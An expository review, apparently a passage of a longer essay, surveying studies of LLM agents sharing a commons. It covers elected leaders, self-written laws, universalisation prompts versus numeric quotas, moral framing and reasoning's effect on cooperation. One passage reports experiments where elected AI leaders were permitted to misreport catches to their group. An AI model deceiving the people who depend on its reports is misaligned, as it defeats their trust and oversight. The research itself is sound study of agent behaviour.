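Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim's fishery. In the basic version, eight agents fish for up to six months, and the remaining stock grows each month by a random factor between 1 and 3. Four of the agents are candidates, each prompted with a persona that fixes how much it values the others' earnings relative to its own, from altruistic through prosocial and individualistic to competitive. The candidates propose fishing policies, the other four agents vote, and the winning policy guides that month's harvest, though agents don't have to follow it. After the harvest, only the leader sees the true catches, and it reports them to the group.

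Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised the total catch by 55.4 percent and survival time by 128.6 percent compared with leaderless groups. Averaging the eight settings in their tables with equal weight gives smaller gains of 43 percent in catch and 58 percent in survival time. The settings differ in the model (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash), the size of the group, and whether the prompt asks for honesty or permits deception.

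| Group | Average total catch | Average months survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 120 | 3.0 |
| Elected leader | 172 | 4.7 |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 188 | 5.5 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 |

Groups with a permanent leader who had a prosocial persona did better than groups that held elections. Elections protect a group from being stuck with a bad leader, and voters did tend to reject competitive candidates. But this works only if there is a good candidate to vote for, and here the experimenters wrote one into the prompt. The groups without leaders had no members with altruistic or prosocial personas, so the comparison can't separate the effect of elections from the effect of adding agents told to care about others. It is therefore poor evidence that institutions can replace good dispositions.

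With Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaders increased the catch rather than survival time. When the prompt asked for honesty, groups without a leader already survived an average of 5.9 months out of six but caught only 114 tons. Groups with elected leaders survived about as long and caught 213 tons. The leaders seem to have helped these cautious agents take more of the fish that the lake could replace.

### Laws that agents write themselves

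Rehm points out that in most studies of this kind the experimenter chooses the institution, and cites Hugo Dante's 2025 work on commons with and without sanctions, among others. In Rehm's study, the agents write the laws themselves. After each harvest, an agent can propose a short computer program that caps catches, fines members, moves fish between members' savings and a common treasury, or permanently removes a member. The simulation tests the law on a copy of the current situation and shows the agents the results. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every month from then on.

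With laws, the share of runs on a stable lake that lasted twelve months without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 percent. This gain could be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. Laws made no difference to this share on the lake that shrinks to a capacity of 65.

The hardest version shrinks the lake to 56 units, which yields 28 units a month, enough for four of the five agents. The group has to remove somebody, live on savings or let somebody starve. No run without laws avoided starvation, and 2.5 percent of runs with laws did.

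The agents readily proposed the necessary law but voted it down. Across all three lakes, they approved 35 percent of proposed catch caps, but only 1.6 percent of laws that would have removed a member named in the preview. Many of these removal laws were also badly designed. On the hardest lake, 91 of 118 would have removed at least two members at once, although removing one would have been enough if the lake was full. Agents voted for laws that would have removed them 6 percent of the time, as one would expect of selfish agents. But agents who would have been spared voted for these laws only 18 percent of the time, which suggests that self-interest was not the only reason for the opposition.

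Rehm had agents vote on different versions of one removal law, and the form of the ballot greatly affected the results. When the preview named the member who would have to leave immediately, 8 percent of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no effect yet, 55 percent were in favour. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had generally understood the law.

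Moral wording still had a large effect inside the institution. In a separate test with a fixed removal law and the hardest conditions, agents accepted their own removal 34 percent of the time. A sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and a sentence about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Letting agents govern themselves may therefore not replace moral prompts, because the agents' votes may depend on the same sort of prompt.

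Rehm also tried changing the institution on the hardest lake. When one agent could pass laws alone, 15 percent of runs avoided starvation. Extended reasoning raised the figure to 27.5 percent, and so did giving the group a treasury of 100 units. The treasury was large enough to save everyone, since a well-managed lake falls short of what five agents need by at most 7 units a month, or 84 units a year. Nearly three quarters of the groups with a treasury failed anyway. They still had to look after the lake and pass a law to share out the treasury.

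### Who enforces the rules, and for whom

A contract needs somebody to enforce it. In CoopEval the program transfers the points automatically, and in Rehm's fishery the program carries out every law. If players could refuse to hand over points, a free-rider in the three-player game would keep its 2 points and the contract would change nothing. This is a serious limitation for anonymous assistants that share an online service, since nobody can collect a payment from an agent they can't identify. The service could charge for each request, because it controls access. Repeating the game needs no enforcer, but it recovered far less of the possible gain than contracts did in the public-goods game, and it requires players to be able to tell who did what.

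Mediation requires trust, which CoopEval doesn't test. Its mediator is a program that follows a public plan exactly, so an agent that delegates to it takes no risk of betrayal. The elected leaders in Faulkner and colleagues' study are closer to real intermediaries, because they could misreport the catches. With eight GPT-4.1 agents and a prompt that asked for honesty, groups with elected leaders caught 178 tons, compared with 153 for groups without a leader. When the prompt permitted deception, groups with elected leaders caught 133 tons and groups without a leader caught 127, and the leaders no longer helped the group survive longer. Elected leaders still helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably when deception was permitted.

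Agents may also fail to adopt a mechanism that would help them, as o1-mini's agents did when they left the sanctioning institution. In CoopEval, mainly the weaker models had this problem. In the public-goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts would have made contributing the best choice for each player, whatever the others did, and agents usually signed the contract that won the vote. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was best and then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". Rehm's agents ran on newer models than GPT-4o and still rejected laws that their group needed, though agreeing to expel a member is a far bigger step than agreeing to a small payment.

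Rules that help agents cooperate can also help them collude. In the traveler's dilemma, the sellers cooperate by both charging 5, and CoopEval gives them the maximum score, although in a real market their customers would pay the higher price. Tewolde accepts that researchers also need to ask who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it. The same problem could arise in a commons if a group of agents agreed on a sensible way to divide a service's capacity among themselves and left none for anyone else.

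## Whether the prompt works as a moral principle or as a number

The universalisation prompt is a sentence that raises the thought of everyone taking too much and gives the largest amount that everyone can safely take. Adding it kept many resources from collapsing, but this result can't show which part made the difference. If the moral principle did, a similar sentence might help agents outside the simulation that share a service whose capacity nobody knows. But if the agents relied on the number, somebody has to calculate a quota first, and the moral part may be unnecessary.

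Piatti and colleagues explain the idea with an example that contains no number. In it, a naive model might plan to take as many fish as it can, but having to consider "we each take as many fish as we can" would reveal the danger. The sentence they gave the agents included the safe catch for the current month, so their experiment doesn't test the reasoning in the example.

### Traces of a quota in the original results

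If agents simply treated the number as a quota, they would take equal amounts, because all five read the same figure. If they followed it from the first month, each would also catch exactly 120 tons over the year. The table shows how close eight models came to these results in the fishery when they had the prompt. Equality is 100 percent when every agent ends with the same total.

| Model | Months survived | Tons per agent | Equality |
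|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120.0 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 117.2 | 100% |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 12 | 108.9 | 98% |
| Qwen-110B | 12 | 88.0 | 97% |
| Llama-3-70B | 12 | 78.7 | 96% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 12 | 70.9 | 92% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.0 | 61.6 | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.0 | 41.9 | 85% |

GPT-4-turbo fits the quota pattern perfectly and GPT-4o nearly does. But these models are also the most likely to work out the figure themselves, so a principle that prompted them to calculate it could have produced the same catches. The weaker models fit the pattern less well. Mixtral's agents sustained the fish stock all year with an average catch of just under 6 tons a month. They may have overfished early and then followed the lower figures the program gave them, or they may have read the sentence as a general warning to be careful.

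The quota explanation fits the pasture results less well. The safe number is also 10, yet Llama-3-70B and Mixtral, which both saved the lake in every run, used up the grass almost immediately. A model that only copied the number should have copied it for sheep too. The pasture sentence is clumsier than the lake sentence because it gives both a number of flocks and the hectares they eat, but the river sentence has the same form, and Llama-3-70B saved the river every time. So a number in the prompt isn't always enough to protect the resource, even when a moral principle comes with it.

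Numbers may also have influenced the runs without the prompt. GovSim's basic instructions include an example in which five fishers catch 30 tons from a lake of 90, or 6 tons each. Without the universalisation prompt, GPT-4o's agents caught 71 tons each over twelve months, which is 5.9 tons a month. Curvo and colleagues' replication got the same total. This could be a coincidence, and most other models were given the same example and emptied the lake. But the example's influence would explain why GPT-4o, which was able to keep the lake healthy, left so many fish uncaught, and why its catch rose towards 120 tons once the prompt contained the number 10.

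### Prompts with and without numbers

Silverio et al. looked at the number and the principle separately, using recent small models, including Phi-4 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They confirmed that the universalisation prompt improves results, but attributed the improvement mainly to the numerical instructions. They then extended GovSim with a wider set of social reasoning frameworks and found that strategies with explicit numerical guidance consistently did better than abstract ethical prompts.

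This is the most direct evidence against the moral reading of the prompt, and it is stronger because numbers also improved prompts based on ethical ideas other than universalisation. The choice of ethical idea therefore probably matters less than Piatti and colleagues supposed.

Still, a moral principle can be useful even if a prompt that gives a number works better than an abstract one. An abstract appeal leaves the agent with a calculation to do, and a small model may get it wrong. An agent trying to take no more than everyone could take might still make GPT-4o-mini's apparent mistake of dividing the whole stock instead of its growth. An experimenter who saw only the catches could not distinguish this agent from one that had ignored the principle.

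In the other replication with newer models, van Erven and colleagues varied how abstractly the prompt expressed universalisation. They also tried the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks people to choose a society's rules without knowing which position in it they will occupy, so that nobody can tailor the rules to their own advantage. All five fishers in GovSim have the same position, so hiding it matters less than it would in a society of rich and poor. The veil could still discourage an agent from planning to be the one fisher who takes extra, because it might turn out to be one of the other four.

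van Erven and colleagues found that older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer models coped better when the limits were only implicit. This is roughly what one would expect if the number makes up for weak arithmetic. An older model needs somebody to do the calculation, and a newer one can do it alone.

It doesn't follow that the principle is what helps the newer models, because some of them need no help. DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fishery in every run without the prompt, so neither a number nor a principle could have made the fishery last longer. In one mixed group that Curvo and colleagues describe, a DeepSeek-V3 agent told a GPT-4o-mini agent that the lake would run down if they all raised their catches, and proposed a limit of 10 tons each. The DeepSeek-V3 agent produced both parts of the universalisation prompt unaided. To show that a principle helps, an experimenter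 needs a model that can calculate the limit but overharvests anyway.

The two replications are compatible if differences in the models' ability explain their different results. Silverio et al. focused on small models, which benefit most from being given the number. But both replications used Phi-4 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, so release date alone can't determine which models need it.

### A number without a reason

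Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) ran the closest test on newer models of what effect a number has by itself. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, they put a pre-filled number into the prompt without any moral or practical argument for it, and measured how much more likely each model became to choose that number.

In the commons game used by Montero-Porras and colleagues, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, once. If the group takes *X* tokens in total, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025*X*, so each token taken makes the others worth less, and at a total of 92 they are worth nothing. The group earns the most when each player takes about 11.5, while the Nash equilibrium is 18.4 each. Of the six pre-filled numbers they tried, 26 is the most revealing, because neither self-interest nor any moral standard would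 justify taking it. If all four players took 26, the total would be 104, which would destroy the resource.

The prompt stated the number and then added one of four sentences, all of which left the model free to change the number. The table gives the probability that a model chose 26.

| Model | "Pre-selected"; can change it | "Pre-filled"; may keep it or choose another | "Shown by default"; choose whatever you prefer | "The system suggests" it |
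|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62% | 99% | 49% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 33% | 86% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 88% | 50% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A bare number can evidently change a model's choice substantially, even when following it makes no sense. Across all six numbers, the probability of the pre-filled value rose by an average of 42 to 70 percentage points, depending on the sentence. The sentence that most emphasised the model's freedom to choose had the weakest effect, and it reduced the influence of the socially best number as much as that of a harmful one.

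Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model. This holds for Qwen3.5-9B, which went from always refusing to accepting 90 percent of the time, but not for GPT-5.1 or Llama-3.3-70B, whose responses to 26 hardly depended on the wording.

They also ran a game in which four players decide how much to contribute to a public good that needs at least 60 tokens in total. The pull was weaker there, between 15 and 43 points on average, and two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, barely reacted. Gemma had readily followed the number 26 in the commons game under some wordings, so even a single model's tendency to follow numbers isn't fixed.

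These results make the quota explanation more plausible, but a bare number is more likely to influence the models in this setting than in GovSim. The models had to answer immediately, without explanation, and the experimenters turned off reasoning in the GPT models. GovSim's agents write out their working before they choose, so an agent that calculates what happens to the resource may notice that 26 is a bad choice.

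### What a fair comparison would need

Defenders of the principle can reply that the number in GovSim isn't morally neutral. The lake's limit of 50 tons applies only to the total catch. The figure of 10 tons per fisher comes from assuming that everybody will take the same amount. An agent told "10" has therefore received the conclusion of a universalisation argument, even if it never sees the argument.

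They can also reply that a number gives a free-rider no reason to respect it. Montero-Porras and colleagues' results weaken this reply, since several models accepted a number that came with no reason. But those models had no time to think of an objection, and the principle might matter more to agents that have that time.

Separating the two requires four versions of the prompt. The wording below is only an illustration.

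| | No number | With the number |
|---|---|---|
| No principle | The standard instructions | "10 tons" |
| With the principle | "Consider what would happen if everyone took as much as you." | "If everyone takes more than 10 tons, the lake will shrink." |

Piatti and colleagues tested the top-left and bottom-right versions, and many more runs lasted the full year with the complete sentence. The abstract prompts in the two replications are closest to the bottom-left version, and they helped less than prompts with numbers, at least with the weaker models. Montero-Porras and colleagues come closest to testing the top-right version, but their game has a single round, so no resource has to last until the next month.

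Some evidence elsewhere suggests that moral wording can work without a number. In Rehm's fishery, a sentence about duty to the community made agents far more likely to accept their own removal. They were voting yes or no, so they had no quantity to copy. Choosing a harvest is different, though, because an agent trying to do its duty can vote for a law but may not be able to work out how many fish to leave.

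Two further versions of the prompt would make the comparison more informative. One would give the limit for the whole group, 50 tons, and leave the agent to decide its own share, whereas the number 10 already assumes an equal division. The other would keep the universalisation sentence but replace 10 with 15. The sentence would still be true, because the lake shrinks if everyone takes more than 15 tons. An agent that treats the number as a quota would take 15, while one that works out the consequences would find that 15 each is already too much, since it leaves 25 tons, which grow to only 50.

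### The same arithmetic in a shared house

The full comparison could still mislead if it used only one story. In Curvo and colleagues' shared-house scenario, agents clear rubbish instead of catching fish. The scenario includes neither a safe quota nor a universalisation sentence, yet most of the models that failed in the fishery succeeded in the house. The table compares those models' results in the house and in both versions of the fishery.

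| Model | Fishery, no prompt | Fishery, universalisation prompt | House, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 months | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

For seven of the eight models, changing the story helped at least as much as adding the prompt. Most strikingly, the prompt did not help the two Llama-2 models, but with the changed story they kept the house habitable for all or almost all of the year.

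These models may simply favour large numbers, which would help them in the house but lead them to overfish the lake. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, showed the opposite pattern, lasting slightly longer than one month in the fishery and failing immediately in the house, as a model that picks small numbers would.

We can therefore learn little about morality from the house, but we can learn something about experiments with prompts. If a different story can change the results more than the universalisation prompt does, a new sentence might also change them for reasons unrelated to its meaning. An experimenter can check for this by adding a sentence of similar length that contains no advice. If a number and a principle both work in the fishing scenario, they should also have to work in the sheep and rubbish scenarios before anyone draws a general conclusion.

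### Moral stakes without a safe harvest

GovSim can't show whether agents will act morally when doing so leaves them worse off in the long run, because restraint in GovSim eventually benefits each agent if the others also show it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduces the MoralSim simulation, in which acting morally always requires the agent to give something up.

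Each agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma or public-goods game against one opponent. A neutral version presents only the game, and three others add a moral context. In one, business partners have signed a contract to report and pool their true earnings. In another, rival technology companies can violate their users' privacy to gain an advantage. In the third, competing manufacturers choose between a cheap, harmful production process and a safe one.

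In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, two companies each get half of the new users if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 percent and the other gets 25 percent. If both violate it, the scandal reduces the number of new users by 40 percent, and each company gets 30 percent of the original total. Each company therefore gets more users by violating privacy, whatever its rival does.

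In the main experiment, the opponent either always cooperates or always defects, whatever the agent does, so cooperating can't bring a better response later. The prompt also doesn't state a goal. Backmann and colleagues score an agent's morality by how often it cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and what share of its money it contributes in the public-goods game.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral contexts |
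|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more when the story had moral stakes. Average cooperation across the nine models rose from 17 to 41 percent, so moral content has some effect even when it doesn't help the agent maximise its own earnings. But no model behaved morally throughout, and six of the nine still averaged below 50 percent despite an explicit duty such as a signed contract.

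Backmann and colleagues also report that earnings fell as morality rose, but this follows from how they measure earnings. They use a scale from the worst to the best result available against the opponent's move. In both games, the selfish choice always gives the best result and full cooperation the worst, so the morality and earnings scores must add up to about 100 percent.

The morality score is also rather strict, since refusing to cooperate with an opponent who always cheats counts as a moral failure. An agent that always copied its opponent's previous move would score about 50 percent, although most people would call its behaviour fair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 55.8 percent may partly reflect such copying, because its choices matched the opponent's previous move 76 percent of the time.

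Some agents kept cooperating when it threatened their survival. In part of the experiment, the game ended early if an agent earned too little. In the rounds where this could happen, GPT-4o always earned enough to survive in the neutral version but did so only 54 percent of the time in the moral contexts, so the moral context affected at least GPT-4o's behavior.

MoralSim still doesn't isolate the principle, because its moral versions change the whole story, including who the players are and what their choices mean. They also differ in how precisely they define the duty. The contract requires each partner to report actual earnings, and the public-goods version of the privacy story prescribes a contribution. The makers of household cleaner, however, decide how much to give. An average over all three therefore mixes moral duties that specify an amount with duties that don't.

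### Training the principle into the model

A prompt can be left out or reworded, which is a good reason to try training a model to follow the principle instead. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, made two modified versions of GPT-4o, one self-interested and one that gives weight to a Kantian question about what would happen if others acted the same way. Economists call the second type *homo moralis*. In its standard form, due to Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, this agent maximises

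(1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*),

where π(*x*, *y*) is what it earns by choosing *x* while the other player chooses *y*, and κ is the weight it puts on universalisation. At κ = 0 the agent is purely selfish. At κ = 1 it considers only what it would earn if everyone did the same.

Suppose four players with this preference play a public-goods game in which their contributions are doubled and split equally. Giving one more token leaves the giver half a token worse off, but if everybody gave one more, each would gain a token. A player therefore contributes when the weight κ is greater than (1 − κ)/2, which means more than one third. The player needs no quota. A free-rider's argument that not everyone will take too much doesn't remove the player's reason to hold back, because the second term in the formula counts what would happen if everyone did, however unlikely that is.

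In the 2025 version of *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu and colleagues built the training data from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. They had both types of agent expect the opponent to cooperate 33 percent of the time when moving first, 28 percent after seeing cooperation and 11 percent after seeing defection. They then calculated each type's best choices and trained GPT-4o to reproduce them.

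The small dataset shifted behaviour towards the intended type, even outside the game used in training. When asked about self-driving cars, both versions approved of cars that save the most lives. The self-interested version was less willing to buy one when the scenario put its own family at risk, while the moral version gave the same answer whoever was in the car.

But the training may have taught something other than universalisation. In a simulated market with two sellers, under prompts that emphasised competition, the self-interested version charged the Nash equilibrium price and the moral version charged well below it. Under the formula, a seller considers what it would earn if both sellers charged the same price, which should favour a high price because that is best for the pair. The moral version seems to have learned that being moral means charging less, which is reasonable but not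 what the formula implies. Lu and colleagues did not train on markets, so the low prices may come from what GPT-4o had already learned about morality.

*MoralReason* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for reasoning according to a chosen ethical theory. Training in utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall consequences, raised a model's score for that theory from 0.207 to 0.964 on dilemmas unlike those used in training. Training in deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, raised the corresponding score from 0.207 to 0.657, though performance declined after the 75th training step. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, was harder to train.

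The utilitarian model scored only 0.014 for deontology and 0.022 for virtue ethics, the two theories its training did not reward. These low scores don't show that the model has lost the ability to reason in other ways, because its three scores add up to 1 and a large gain for one theory has to lower the combined score of the other two. The deontological model's scores also add up to 1, apart from rounding.

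Neither project tested its models on a shared resource that can collapse. A trained preference would remove the need to put a moral sentence in every prompt, but an agent with the right preference could still miscalculate the safe harvest. Lu and colleagues used the same method to train the selfish agent and the moral one, so an owner who finds that restraint costs money can train it away.

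## Whether reasoning itself lowers cooperation

If an owner can train restraint out of a model on purpose, a developer might also do it by accident while training a model to reason. The evidence so far is mixed. In GovSim, van Erven and colleagues found that models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public-goods game, every reasoning model gave less on average than every non-reasoning one. The two experiments used different games and mostly different models, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

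### More steps for the same model

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) varied how much a single model, GPT-4o, reasoned. The model played one round of the four-player public-goods game with a doubled pool, in which each player either contributes all of its 100 points or keeps them. A contributor gets back 50 of its own points. The prompt states no goal and says that matters such as trust and future interaction are uncertain.

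When GPT-4o answered without intermediate steps, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then had it write out a set number of reasoning steps before deciding (chain-of-thought prompting). Cooperation fell steeply by five or six steps and did not recover with more. With 15 steps, GPT-4o contributed in 33 percent of trials. In a separate test, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. This reduced cooperation by 57.7 percent.

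These effects are large, and a difference between two products can't explain them. But the added steps included more than neutral calculation, because GPT-4o also supplied a goal that the experimenters had left open. In the five-step example that Li and Shirado describe, it clarifies the objective, works through both choices, compares them, and finally considers uncertainty and ensures "self-interest".

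Another weakness of the reflection test is that a request to respond again may suggest that the first answer was wrong, and a model that starts at 96 percent has little room to move except down. It would help to run the same test on a model that usually keeps its points. If reflection made that model more generous, the effect would come more from a tendency to change answers than from greed.

### Pairs of models

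Li and Shirado also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers, running 100 trials of each game with each model. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double.

| Models, without → with reasoning | Share given in dictator game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public-goods game |
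|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in all twelve comparisons, though the size of the drop varied widely. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because extended thinking is a setting on the same model, while the other rows compare separately trained models. It also shows the smallest drop in the public-goods game, and a drop of only 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma. With extended thinking on, Claude still contributed 93% of the time in the public-goods game, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning itself makes models free-ride.

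The results for punishment are mixed. Li and Shirado tested whether a model would give up 6 points to take 30 from someone who had failed to cooperate with it, or from someone who had taken points from a third party. In the first case, the reasoning model punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart in all four pairs. In the second, o1 punished 59 times and GPT-4o 98 times, and Gemini's reasoning model punished 81 times and its counterpart 100 times, but the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more than their counterparts. The same split appeared in the ultimatum game, where a player can reject a low offer, which leaves both players with nothing. DeepSeek-R1 punished every time in the third-party case, so it was not simply maximising its points, since a purely selfish player would never give up points to punish in a single round.

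Li and Shirado took their title from a study by Rand and colleagues in which people who decided quickly gave more, and note that the interpretation of that result is still disputed.

### Ten rounds together

In another experiment, groups of four played the public-goods game for ten rounds, in every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures make sense as the group's combined gain over contributing nothing, but not as the players' own totals, because players in a group that never contributed would each finish with 1,000 points. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's gain, and four players can make 40 contributions in ten rounds, so the maximum gain is 4,000. On this reading, the GPT-4o groups made 98 percent of the possible contributions and the o1 groups made 18.5 percent, which matches the rate of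 about 20 percent that Li and Shirado report for o1. The average player would then have finished with about 1,983 points in a GPT-4o group and 1,185 in an o1 group, a serious loss but much smaller than the fivefold difference between the published figures.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. The two models became more alike as the rounds went on, with GPT-4o contributing less and o1 contributing more. GPT-4o changed more, so in groups with two of each, the share of players contributing fell from 57.5 percent to below 50. Someone choosing between the models by comparing earnings within one group would prefer o1, even though each additional o1 agent lowered the group's earnings.

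### What careful calculation recommends

The results may conflict because the two kinds of game differ. In Li and Shirado's single-round game, keeping the points earns a player 50 more than contributing them, whatever the other three players do. A player that tries to maximize its own points and calculates correctly will therefore keep them.

In GovSim's lake, the same kind of player has good reason to hold back. Suppose four fishers each ask for 10 tons from a full lake of 100 and the fifth asks for all of it. The requests add up to 140 tons, so the program hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random among those who still want more. The first four get their 10 tons each, and the fifth gets the remaining 60, which empties the lake. By taking 10 tons a month, the fifth fisher would have caught 120 tons over the year.

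Taking a smaller excess doesn't benefit a fisher either if the others keep taking 10 tons each. If the fifth fisher takes 20, the lake grows back to only 80. The others then take 40, and the remaining 40 double to 80 again only if the fifth takes nothing. The fifth has then gained 10 tons once and loses 10 tons in every later month.

This depends on how long the fishing lasts. Sixty tons at once equals the catch from six months of restraint, so taking everything would yield more if the fisher expected fewer than six months of fishing, including the current one. With a known last month, the most profitable plan against restrained neighbours would be to wait and empty the lake then, for a total of 170 tons. All five fishers could work this out, and reasoning backwards from the last month would undermine restraint much as it undermines giving in a public-goods game. But Piatti and colleagues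 tell their agents to think about income over "many months" and don't give an end date.

Restraint is the better choice only for a fisher that expects the others to show restraint too. If the other four ask for 100 tons each, a fisher that asks for 10 gets 10, and one that also asks for 100 gets about 20. The lake is therefore partly a coordination problem, and conversation can help because an agent that has worked out the safe catch can tell the others and hear whether they agree. Players in the public-goods games here can't talk to each other.

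| Experiment | What agents know about later rounds | Goal in the prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim | "Many months", no end date | Own long-run income | After each harvest |
| Seven-agent game with a choice of institution | The current round's number, not the total | None | None |
| GPT-4o's single round | Future interaction is "uncertain" | None | None |
| GPT-4o and o1 over ten rounds | After each round, that they will play again | None | None |

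One ability could produce both results, because an agent that calculates more carefully would leave fish in the lake and keep its points in a one-off game. DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fishery in every run of Curvo and colleagues' study, but in Li and Shirado's it contributed in only 23 of 100 public-goods games and cooperated in 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Sensitivity to the payoffs would explain that combination better than a general tendency towards greed or generosity, which would not explain it.

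### When the future matters and models still defect

The explanation is less convincing when a public-goods game is repeated, because careful calculation can then favour giving. In Li and Shirado's game, a player facing others who give until somebody free-rides should give if the chance of another round is above one third. The o1 agents didn't know at first that there would be more rounds, so keeping their points made sense. After each round they learned from the prompt that they would play again with the same group, but their contributions stayed at around 20 percent.

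This doesn't necessarily show that o1 miscalculated. An agent that contributes while the other three players keep their points loses 50, and it has no assurance that anyone will follow. A group that starts near 20 percent can stay there even though every member would gain if they all changed together. The agents couldn't talk, so they couldn't propose this.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *The Memory Curse*, in which two or three copies of one model played repeated dilemmas. They told the agents to aim for the highest total reward in the long run and that there was a 99 percent chance of another round, which gives selfish players a strong reason to protect cooperation. They then varied how many past rounds the agents could see. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the public-goods game when told to reason first.

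| Model | 2 past rounds visible | 80 past rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4% | 4.0% |

Liu and colleagues don't divide the models by training, but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models are the only reasoning models in the table. When they could see a long history of past rounds, they hardly cooperated, even though the stated goal and horizon favoured cooperation. This counts against the idea that reasoning models will cooperate whenever it benefits them. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 100 percent of the time when it could see at least one past round.

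Liu and colleagues also had agents answer without reasoning first, and cooperation then generally fell more slowly as the visible history grew. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate was 100 percent without reasoning and 6.9 percent with it. This was in the game where reasoning lowered the model's cooperation most, evidently the trust game, since it cooperated fully with reasoning in the other three. The size of the drop is therefore not typical, but its direction is hard to explain by incentives.

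The agents' written reasoning suggests why cooperation fell when they saw a longer history. They often listed past defections, which made retaliation easier to justify. In the trust game, the experimenters replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered even though the prompt stayed the same length, so the decline came from what the agents read and reasoned about. Reasoning may still support cooperation when agents think about future rounds instead of past defections.

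To test this, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning about the public-goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in that game rose from 50 to 99.9 percent. Cooperation also rose in two games that were not in the training data, from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 percent in the traveler's dilemma. The experimenters selected examples by their style of reasoning, not by the choice made, but 98 percent of the examples ended in cooperation. Mistral-7B may therefore have learned cooperation as much as forward-looking reasoning.

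### Commons games with reasoning switched on

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, six models share a pool of money that doubles each round, much like GovSim's fish. When all players had equal power, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was the only one whose pool collapsed. It also had the lowest score, 82 percent, on a separate test of choosing a sustainable amount, while every model that scored at least 86 percent lasted all twelve rounds. These results give the foresight explanation only a little support, because the study covers just six models and the gap in scores is small.

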